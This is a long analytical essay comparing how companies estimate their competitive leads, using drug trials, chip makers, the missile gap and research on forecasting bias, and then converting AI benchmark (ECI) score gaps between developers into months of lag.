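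Lilly then set out to show that its drug was better. The American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 751 adults with obesity but without diabetes to the highest dose they could tolerate of either tirzepatide (Lilly's Zepbound) or semaglutide. After 72 weeks, people on tirzepatide had lost 20.2% of their weight and people on semaglutide 13.7%. A Lilly executive quoted by ConsultantLive described this gap of 6.5 percentage points modestly, saying the data "confirm Zepbound as a leading treatment option".

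Novo's answer was CagriSema, which combines semaglutide with a second compound, cagrilintide. Novo expected it to produce an average weight loss of 25% (Andersen, *Novo Nordisk*, 2024) and thought rivals would struggle to beat it (pharmaphorum, *Novo Nordisk sheds billions in value on obesity data*). In the first large trial, reported on December 20, 2024, people who kept to the treatment lost 22.7% of their weight after 68 weeks (Novo Nordisk, *CagriSema demonstrates superior weight loss in adults with obesity or overweight*, 2024). The result was good but below the forecast, and Novo's shares fell by about a fifth.

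Novo then made a more limited claim, telling CNBC that CagriSema was "on par with best-in-class treatments", as NBC Connecticut's *Novo Nordisk shares plunge 20% after disappointing trial results; Lilly jumps* reported. The claim looked fair when compared with an earlier Lilly trial, in which the highest dose of tirzepatide had produced about 22.5% weight loss, but the two trials had different patients and lengths.

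On February 23, 2026, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced the results of REDEFINE 4, a trial in which 809 people took either CagriSema or tirzepatide for 84 weeks. The trial did not meet its aim of showing non-inferiority, meaning that CagriSema was not worse than tirzepatide by more than a margin fixed in advance. Weight loss would have been 23.0% with CagriSema and 25.5% with tirzepatide if everyone had kept to the treatment, and was 20.2% and 23.6% regardless of whether they did.

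According to Økonomisk Ugebrev, a Novo executive told investors that after the disappointing 2024 trial the company had even extended this one to 84 weeks, giving its drug more time, and left everything else unchanged. pharmaphorum's *Head-to-head trial dents Novo Nordisk's obesity hopes* described the result as a significant delay to Novo's plans for an injection as effective as Zepbound, which had already overtaken Wegovy in US sales. Novo planned to start a trial of a higher dose in the second half of 2026. If that trial lasts at least 68 weeks, its results can't come before late 2027.

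In June 2026 Novo's chief scientist, Martin Holst Lange, was more careful about Lilly's next drug, retatrutide. In *Novo’s Lange says ‘jury still out’ on CagriSema amid tough retatrutide comparisons*, he suggested to Kansteiner (2026) that it was too early to rank retatrutide against CagriSema. He was right, because no trial had compared them directly, but this was also the most comfortable thing for him to say after February.

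Then on September 21 Novo announced that CagriSema had beaten tirzepatide in a new trial. KSL's *Novo says CagriSema tops Lilly rival in diabetes patients for weight loss* (2026) reported that patients lost 12.4% of their weight on CagriSema and 9.1% on tirzepatide. The patients had type 2 diabetes and both drugs were at low doses, so this doesn't contradict the February result. B.T.'s *Novos vægttabshåb slår konkurrents i nyt studie* (2026) gives the doses as 1 mg of CagriSema and 5 mg of tirzepatide. The February trial used 2.4 mg and 15 mg.

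The choice of doses may well have favoured Novo. 李, in *诺和诺德减重药CagriSema“遇冷”*, reports another trial from the same day, in which people with obesity or overweight lost 21.0% of their weight after 68 weeks on the 1 mg dose of CagriSema. The full dose produced a 22.7% loss in 2024, so CagriSema seems to lose little of its effect at the low dose. If tirzepatide loses more of its effect, a comparison at low doses will favour CagriSema. Investors were evidently not persuaded, and Novo's shares fell by more than 5% that day, though investors were also reacting to the company's wider plans. The low-dose comparison supports a claim about low doses in people with diabetes, but Novo's best dose has still lost to Lilly's.

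### Registries, endpoints and direct comparison

Novo couldn't easily hide or reinterpret its failure in February. It put the 23% first in its announcement, but admitted in the same headline that the trial had missed its primary endpoint, the main measure that a trial's designers choose in advance. Novo had chosen weight loss after 84 weeks and couldn't switch to a more favorable measure once it saw the data. An AI company usually can, because it may run dozens of benchmarks before a launch and choose which to publish after seeing the results.

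Since 2007, US law has also required drug companies to register most trials beyond phase I in a public database, with each trial's size, main endpoint and expected completion date. Anyone who wants to know how long a first-in-class drug will go without a competitor can look up which rivals are in phase III. The British horizon scanners do this routinely. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* lists trial registries among their main sources, along with company meetings and news reports. No such register exists for AI training runs, so outsiders seldom know that a rival's model exists until its developer announces it.

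The trial stage of a rival's drug also sets a minimum for the lead, because a drug still in phase II won't normally reach patients next month, whatever its maker says. Defenders could not have used any public record of GPT-5.5's progress to tell how soon it would follow Claude Mythos Preview.

Researchers assign patients to groups at random because two groups of patients always differ a little. AI testers mostly don't have this problem, since two models can attempt exactly the same tasks. In principle, a fair comparison of models should be easier and much cheaper than SURMOUNT-5. The hard parts are getting access to both models, giving them equal tools and computing power, and agreeing on the tasks before anyone sees the scores. Some governments and independent evaluators now run head-to-head tests of this kind.

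Comparisons of AI models would have to be faster than drug trials, though. SURMOUNT-5 ran from April 2023 to November 2024, and its full results came out in May 2025. They were still useful then because both drugs were on sale and doctors had to choose between them. Even GPT-4's record lead on the ECI lasted less than a year, so a two-year comparison would cover models that most people had stopped using.

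## Biases and incentives that distort lead estimates

Intel and the drug companies mostly predicted that their own products would arrive sooner than they did, and the clearest errors by AI developers also made the speaker look good. Such errors can come from honest misjudgement, from a company's choice of when to speak, or from a wish to impress or alarm an audience. The cause matters because a reader can correct a steady, honest bias by adding a few months, but a figure that a company adjusts for each audience may have little to do with its real lead.

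### Dates for one's own work

The planning fallacy makes a company's lead look longer because the company underestimates how long its own work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they thought most likely, and only about half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

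In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% about possible problems. The students also tended to blame earlier delays on circumstances that wouldn't recur. Pirzada reasoned similarly in 2018, when he argued that Intel's problems with 10nm wouldn't carry over to 7nm.

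In a 1993 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this way of forecasting the inside view. The outside view starts from how long similar projects took. Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in Israel in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. When someone asked a member at the time about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years.

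Buehler and colleagues found that people predict they will finish their own tasks too early, while observers predict that other people will finish too late. Both errors lengthen a claimed lead. Suppose a company expects to finish in month 6 and its rival in month 12, but both finish in month 10. The company claimed a six-month lead and has none. Four months of that error come from its own date and two from its rival's. It isn't clear how well these findings carry over from students to companies, which study their rivals more closely than a student studies a stranger.

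The students' forecasts were still informative, because those who predicted a later date usually finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 in the thesis study. An outsider who knew the usual overrun could have corrected the predictions fairly well. The bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience with the current task. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites work that found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

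The chips and drugs on record were late, as the planning fallacy predicts, but poor yields and regulators' questions could also explain much of the delay. The AI record is only consistent with the fallacy. Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama and Musk's for Grok 4.7 were both too optimistic about unfinished models, but Graham's estimate can't be an example because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when he spoke.

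### Forgetting how good the competition is

Competitor neglect means judging one's position from one's own strengths and giving too little weight to what rivals are doing. It too makes a lead look longer. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested it with a game in which each player decided whether to enter a market with limited room. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The group's total profit was therefore:

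total profit = $50 − $10 × (number of entrants − capacity)

When the market had room for four entrants, the entrants as a group lost money if more than nine entered. Some rounds ranked players by chance and others by skill, such as how well they did in a quiz. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Many of them expected the entrants as a group to lose money but still expected to make a profit themselves, so they hadn't simply failed to notice that the market would be crowded.

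The effect was strongest among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that these players seem to have forgotten that the others had volunteered for the same reason. A leading AI company is in a similar position. Its managers may have good reason to think their researchers are exceptional, but rival labs also hired people who expected to win.

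Intel's 2017 claim comes closest to showing competitor neglect in practice. The company compared its planned 10nm process with its rivals' 10nm processes, even though TSMC's schedule for a denser process was already public. But that comparison may also have been good marketing. An AI developer can make the same mistake by comparing its own unreleased model with a rival's released one.

### When people rank themselves too low

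People do not always overestimate their lead over others. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated three errors that earlier research had often mixed together: overrating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and being too sure of one's estimate. They gave 82 participants 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, but before seeing any results, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, earning more money for accurate estimates.

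| | Easy quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 8.86 | 0.71 |
| Error in estimating own score | −0.22 | +0.79 |
| Error in estimating own advantage over the other person | +0.48 | −1.36 |

After hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but overestimated other people's even more, so they ranked themselves too low. After easy quizzes, they ranked themselves too high.

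Moore and Healy explain this by how much people know. Someone who has just had a surprising result can't tell how much of it was due to the task and how much to their own skill or luck, so a sensible guess about other people falls between the original expectation and the new result:

expected result for others = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × own result

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when results depend more on the individual and less on the task. Suppose a developer expects a new training method to add 6 points to its score on the ECI, and it adds 14. If w is 0.5, the developer should expect a rival that tries the same method to gain 10 points. It will then believe it leads by 4 points, or about three and a half months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. If the method works equally well for everyone, the real lead is zero. If the method had added only 2 points, the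 developer would have expected its rival to gain 4 and thought itself behind.

Building a frontier model is hard, but in this theory the bias depends on whether the work goes better or worse than expected. A company is most likely to overrate its lead just after an unexpected success. Anthropic's estimate fits, because it came just after Mythos Preview's jump in cyber ability. Kenneth Frazier's underestimate of his rivals in 2020 also fits, because Covid-19 vaccines arrived much sooner than earlier vaccines had.

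Collins describes a 2007 study by Moore and others that found the same pattern in decisions to start a business. Too many people entered industries that looked easy, and too few entered those that looked hard. But the evidence on ranking is mixed. Grieco and Hogarth tested Moore and Healy's explanation in four experiments. Their results matched its predictions about how people estimate their own scores, but people showed no overconfidence when they ranked themselves, even on easy tasks.

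Most companies could also think they are above average without any of them reasoning badly. For example, ten AI developers, five strong and five weak, might not know which kind they are. If all five strong ones and three of the weak ones pass an internal milestone, each of those eight can correctly put its chance of being strong at five in eight. Eight of the ten then have good reason to think they are probably in the top half. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, ran two experiments designed to detect overconfidence that rational reasoning couldn't produce, and found none in either.

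Overconfidence is a more consistent error. Moore and Healy found that ranges that should have contained the true score about 90% of the time did so only 73% of the time, and 55% when people made their estimates before seeing the quiz. This error makes a range for a lead too narrow but doesn't shift it up or down. If errors follow a bell curve, people whose ranges contain the true value 55% of the time need ranges a little over twice as wide to reach 90%. Widening Graham's range of six to 18 months by that much would make it cover everything from an immediate match to about two years. The wider range would have included GPT-5.5, but this is only an illustration because Axios didn't report how sure he was of his range.

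### Speaking at the high point

An unbiased company can still give a false impression of its lead by choosing when to talk about it. Suppose a company is one month ahead of its rival on average. Luck and the timing of releases add three months to its lead in good quarters and subtract three in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. The company talks about its lead only in good quarters, when it is four months ahead.

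| Quarter | True lead (months) | What the company announces | Average lead one quarter later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | A lead of four months | 1 |
| Bad | −2 | Nothing | 1 |

Although every announcement is accurate, anyone who relies on them will think the company is usually four months ahead, when the true average is one. The lead will also seem to shrink by three months after each announcement, on average, even though nothing about the two companies has changed. In the company's bad quarters, the rival can truthfully announce that it is two months ahead, so the public hears about a new leader every few months without ever learning that the two are nearly level.

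Companies tend to talk about their lead when they are ahead, so even an accurate claim is a poor guide to their future position. This selection effect is worse if a company measures its lead with a noisy test, because it will then tend to speak when the test has overstated its position.

AI developers make many of their claims at launches, when they usually compare best with competitors, so these claims can overstate their typical lead. Musk called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world on the day it came out, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. The short stays at the top of the ECI also fit this selection effect, but nobody seems to have measured it by comparing what developers say at launches with what they say at other times. The effect explains little about Intel's claim to be ahead in 2017, when rivals were already making denser chips. The British horizon scanners partly avoided the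 problem in their drug data by asking companies for dates instead of waiting for announcements.

### Announcing early and stopping late

Companies can also gain by overstating their lead. An early announcement may persuade customers to wait and rivals to give up. Suppose a competitor would have to spend $100 million on a product that earns $300 million if it arrives first and $50 million if it arrives second. If the competitor puts its chance of arriving first at 40%, it expects the product to earn $150 million and goes ahead. If an announcement, true or false, convinces it that the chance is only 10%, it expects $75 million and drops the project.

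In a 2001 paper, Bayus, Jain and Rao studied "vaporware", software products that companies announce and then deliver late or never. They concluded that some companies had done this deliberately to keep competitors out of their markets. A release date chosen for that reason is too early, so it exaggerates the company's lead, as the planning fallacy does.

Claiming a lead to discourage competitors seems unlikely to work well between the largest AI developers. They have already spent billions on staff and computing power, and rivals matched OpenAI's leading models within about two to three and a half months, however confident OpenAI sounded. An announcement can even speed rivals up by showing them what is possible. Such claims might work better on customers or on small newcomers, such as the team whose chances Altman called hopeless in 2023. Musk's promise of Grok 4.7 within three to four weeks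 could be an attempt to keep customers, but it could equally be ordinary optimism.

Managers can also gain by keeping a weak project going. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared young drug companies, which had only one or two drugs in development, with established ones. A company should move a drug from phase I to phase II only if:

p × X − I ≥ A

Here p is the chance of success, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. A manager who would lose a job or years of specialised work if the project ended also counts a private benefit, b:

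p × X − I + b ≥ A

With invented figures of $200 million for X, $24 million for I and $6 million for A, the drug needs a 15% chance of success to justify the trial. A private benefit worth $10 million lowers the manager's threshold to 10%.

The study followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, and its results match this prediction:

| | Established companies | Young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
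|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved to phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that moved to phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Earlier research attributed large companies' better late-stage record to experience. Guedj and Scharfstein argue against this. Their best evidence is the figures for cash, since it is hard to see why inexperience alone would do more damage at companies with more money. But they acknowledge that b could also represent simple over-optimism about the drug.

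The study measured decisions to continue projects, not claims about a lead. But a manager who continues a doubtful project must keep giving a completion date for it, and that date makes the company look closer to success than it is. If the same motive operates in AI, estimates from new, well-funded developers with a single flagship model deserve the most doubt. Outsiders can't check for this motive without knowing which training runs developers have abandoned.

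### Investors, recruits and governments

Companies benefit from claiming a lead because investors want to back the company that will win, and researchers would mostly rather work at a leading lab. Intel first presented its three-year lead at an investor day, and Novo Nordisk's shares fell by about a fifth when its drug did well but missed the company's forecast. In the United States, listed companies also have more legal protection for forecasts than for statements of present fact, provided they add suitable warnings, which gives them a reason to make their boldest claims about the future. AI developers' claims about existing models have held up better than their forecasts, which is consistent with this incentive, but forecasts are harder to get right anyway.

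Developers also have reasons to sound modest about their lead. In his "code red" memo, Altman told OpenAI staff that a rival was a serious threat, and a warning like that can motivate people to work harder.

Governments can reward companies for claiming that a rival is close, which gives companies a reason to understate their lead. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer reports that OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason for building data centres faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright rules on training data. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three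 times more than the United States on AI.

None of this proves that the speakers were wrong about China or didn't believe what they said. What a company gains from a claim about China's progress also depends on the policy it wants. Anthropic supports strict limits on chip exports to China, and it can argue for them by warning that China might catch up or by pointing out that China hasn't. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposes the limits and would gain little from either argument.

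### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of 1958 to 1961 shows how far officials can overestimate a rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and soon afterwards launched the first satellites. A year later US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

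By mid-1960 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in place, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, while the US Air Force's intelligence chief had predicted fifty. The national estimate came down only in September 1961, to 10 to 25 launchers, a figure reproduced in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. US intelligence agencies attributed the reduction to much better information. Earlier figures had ranged from 50 to 200, according to Weapons and Warfare.

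The Air Force did not accept the cut. Its intelligence chief dissented in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, published by the US State Department. He still believed that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and expected them to have 250 by mid-1963. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, and put the total force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

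| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimated number | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Intelligence agencies, August 1958 | 100 | 4 |
| Mid-1960 | Air Force intelligence chief | 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies | 10–25 | 4 |
| 1961 or 1962 | Intelligence agencies, August 1958 | 500 | Still only 205–235 in mid-1964 |
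| Mid-1963 | Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 250 | Still only 205–235 in mid-1964 |

The later counts of four exclude missiles at the Soviet test range. The forecast of 500 was at least two and a half years too early, because the later estimate was for no more than 350 launchers even by mid-1965.

The Air Force wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, so it had an interest in high estimates of the Soviet force. The Soviet government also wanted to look strong, and the September estimate noted that it had worked hard through propaganda to create an image of great ICBM strength. An official who warns about a rival may therefore be repeating the rival's own boasts. The same could happen in AI if American companies warned legislators about Chinese models based on scores that Chinese companies had chosen to publish.

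Even so, much of the error was probably honest. A CIA history (1975) places "an information gap of major proportions" at the center of the dispute and says that spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed that gap in late 1961. The best evidence of self-interest is that the Air Force kept its high figure after the other agencies had dropped theirs. But its intelligence chief also made a reasonable, though mistaken, technical argument that the Soviets had probably deployed the missile in large numbers because it had been ready early and had performed well in tests.

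### Telling honest error from strategy

One way to separate error from strategy is to compare what a company tells the public with what it expects in private:

public error = private error + difference between the private and public forecasts

Suppose a company privately expects to finish in month 14, tells investors month 10, and finishes in month 18. Its public forecast was eight months too early. Four of those months were honest error, and the other four arose because the company gave investors a date it didn't believe.

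Doos and colleagues found that drug companies' confidential predictions were four to five months too early on average. Nobody seems to have collected the same companies' public predictions, which would help show how much salesmanship adds to the error. If the public dates had been nine months too early, for example, salesmanship would account for about half the error. Experiments by Buehler and colleagues provide similar evidence. Students were no less optimistic when told that researchers would check their accuracy, so they probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

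Private figures from chip makers and AI developers become public only occasionally. Intel fell behind its internal target for 7nm yields, and OpenAI missed internal targets for revenue and users. These cases suggest that some of the companies' optimism is sincere. But managers often set targets they don't expect to meet, to keep people working hard, so a missed target is weaker evidence than a missed forecast would be.

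Another way to test for bias is to compare what a company tells different audiences. If it tells investors in March that it is twelve months ahead of Chinese developers and tells a Senate committee in the same month that it is three months ahead, new evidence is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison works only if both statements concern the same rival and the same capability and are made close together, because a real lead can change within a few months.

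There is no public record of any of the main AI developers giving contradictory estimates of its lead to different audiences. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018 and predicted in 2024 that Llama would lead the industry, but he could easily have believed both. Matching statements wouldn't prove that a company was honest, because investors and legislators read the same news, and a company that wants to exaggerate therefore has good reason to tell everyone the same thing.

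Neither test works when people come to believe what suits them. A chief executive who has spent months persuading investors that the next model will win may give the same forecast in private. Musk's record fits this explanation, but it also fits the planning fallacy. He publicly admitted that Grok 4.7 and 4.8 trailed Anthropic's best models, which a purely strategic speaker would probably have avoided, yet he kept predicting that a later version would pass them. Graham's range is just as hard for outsiders to explain, because it suited Anthropic but could also have been an honest forecast. Anthropic's internal forecasts from before April 7, 2026, would help settle the question, but the company hasn't published them.

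## Turning benchmark scores into months

Anyone who distrusts a company's account of its own lead can estimate the lead from public test scores. This requires putting scores from many tests on one scale, then converting a difference on that scale into months. Estimates of the gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models in early 2026 range from four to eight months, depending on how each step is done.

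### One scale for many tests

Benchmarks go out of date quickly because the best models soon get nearly every question right, and testers seldom run every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around both problems by combining 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible scores, but the models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the others. If ten models were tested on both benchmark A and benchmark B and all did much worse on B, then B is harder. A researcher can then compare a new model tested only on B with an old one tested only on A.

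The ECI uses the same approach, with 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models become more capable, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

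Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Running the formula backwards turns a score, p, into a capability:

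C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML comes out at about 150, and so does one that scores 72% on ARC-AGI, even if the two have never been run on the same benchmark. Epoch AI doesn't know the difficulties and slopes in advance, so it estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. It ignores release dates, developers and computing power, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

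The benchmark scores determine models' capabilities only relative to one another. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, so it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' version, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. By that rule, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

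### Two ways to get months

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the gap between two developers has a width and a height. The width is already a length of time:

horizontal lag = follower's release date − earliest date on which a leader had reached the same score

The height is in points, so it needs a rate of progress to convert it:

vertical lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ points gained per year

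Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged by four months, measured horizontally, or eight points, measured vertically. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 14 points a year, the vertical lag is 12 × 8 ÷ 14, or 6.9 months. The 90% interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, converts to 6 to 9.4 months, so even the low end is two months longer than the horizontal result.

Most of the disagreement comes from how Epoch AI defined catching up. It redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model beat an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI treated the two as level, so an open-weight model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

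A six-month lag also fits the measured rate of progress better than a four-month lag. The closed models score eight points higher than the open-weight models. Gaining those points in four months would require a pace of 24 points a year, while gaining them in six would require 16, which is close to the measured 14. Six months is therefore the best estimate, and four is better read as the shortest lag that the scores plausibly allow. Epoch AI adds that both may be too short, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

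The vertical method has a weakness too, because the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI earlier estimated the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. At the older rate, an eight-point gap would be a lag of a full year. An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models used to set the scale, are 20 points apart. That converts to 17 months at 14 points a year, but GPT-5 came out only 13 and a half months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between those releases, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts almost five points above its line for non-reasoning models.

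A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 points in May to 161.7 in September, a difference equivalent to two months of progress. OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points in Epoch AI's July figures, but in September's, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. With September's scores, the average gap between open-weight and closed models over January to May grows from eight points to about nine, and the vertical lag grows to nearly eight months.

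### Why the newest lead has no length yet

The horizontal method can't measure a current lead, because it needs a follower that has already caught up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. No other company's model had matched its score by August 13, when the newest models in Epoch AI's September data came out, so those data showed only that the lead had lasted at least 65 days. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had passed that score by October 23, so the lead over the first rival to match it was between two and four and a half months.

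Leaving out leads that haven't ended makes the average too short. Suppose rivals closed a company's first two leads after two and three months, and its third has lasted five months so far. The two finished leads average 2.5 months, but the average for all three will be at least 3.3 months.

The vertical method does give a figure at once. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model was 5.2 points below Fable 5, or 4.4 months at 14 points a year. But this is roughly how long the leaders took to climb those 5.2 points, and Moonshot might be faster or slower. A forecast should use the follower's own speed:

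months until the follower catches up = 12 × score gap ÷ follower's points per year

From DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese models gained about 12 points a year. At that rate, they would need a little over five months to reach Fable 5's level. This is only a projection, and one unusually good or bad model could change it by months.

### Seven estimates of the open-weight lag

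Researchers have measured the open-weight lag more often than any other, so it best shows how much estimates depend on the measure used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the horizontal method to the Artificial Analysis index. For each open-weight model that set a new record, it finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

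| Estimate | Yardstick | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| LessWrong analysis, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| LessWrong analysis, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
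| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

The rise from three months to four between Epoch AI's first two estimates may not be real. The precise figure in October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which easily includes four. Epoch AI also changed its method, first averaging the lag over score levels and later over days. Both estimates were generous about what counted as catching up. The October one, for example, counted DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 after 14 months, even though it scored a point less.

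Raschka's figure shows why the day of measurement matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. If progress is steady:

average lag = lag at release + ½ × time between the follower's releases

A developer that releases a model every three months, and is three months behind at each release, is four and a half months behind on average, because the lag grows until the next release. The developer will naturally cite the three-month figure in its announcements. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also measures the lag at release, which is one reason its figures are lower than most of the others.

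The choice of tests makes a larger difference. The LessWrong analysis, which used about 110 data points, suggests that the lag is longer on private questions because open-weight developers train more heavily towards public tests, or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. But the lag on private questions may be overestimated. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this access may have helped closed models cross some thresholds early.

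The lag in cybersecurity is also longer than the general one. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an essay by a researcher in the field, says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. The upper half of that range is longer than any estimate in the table. The longer lags could reflect real work that benchmarks leave out, but the range is a judgement and is hard to reconcile with the lag of six months or less on every general index.

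A reasonable reading of these figures is that the lag in general ability was about six months in early 2026 and about three in late 2026. The lag on private tests was probably longer throughout, and the lag on hacking was still six or seven months in October.

### One developer against another

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a poor guide to how far apart two companies are, because it compares the best models from each group. The lag starts when the first closed model reaches a given score, whichever company made it. A specific closed developer may have reached that score much later, or not at all.

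In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3, from the open-weight developer Moonshot, came out 133 days after OpenAI first reached the same score and 49 days after Anthropic did. Google, xAI and Meta hadn't reached it by mid-August. Moonshot was therefore more than four months behind the closed frontier and ahead of three of the five largest American developers.

Both methods can also compare individual companies using the same data. The horizontal lag is measured from the first model by any other company that scored at least as high. The vertical lag is the gap in points to Fable 5 divided by a pace of 14 points a year.

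| Company | Best model by mid-August 2026 | ECI | Horizontal lag (months) | Vertical lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | None | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | None | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

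When the same strict rule applies to everyone, the two methods agree to within a month. This supports the explanation that Epoch AI's generous rule caused most of the disagreement in May.

The table looks more precise than it is. Muse Spark 1.2 scored a tenth of a point more than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released in December. If Muse Spark had scored a tenth of a point less, its horizontal lag would have been almost eight months instead of six. Each score also has a margin of error. If the errors in Kimi K3's and Fable 5's scores are independent, the 90% margin on the gap between the two scores is about four points, or three and a half months. Moonshot's vertical lag of 4.4 months could then be anywhere from about one month to eight.

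The choice of index matters for single companies too. On the Artificial Analysis index, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August. On the ECI it was five points lower, and the two models' 90% intervals did not overlap. Musk and a critic could therefore have fairly disagreed that month about whether xAI had caught up with OpenAI or was half a year behind.

Lags of this kind can also disappear suddenly. Google's five-month lag in August was based on a model from its smaller, cheaper Flash line. By late October, its larger Gemini 4 Argon was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

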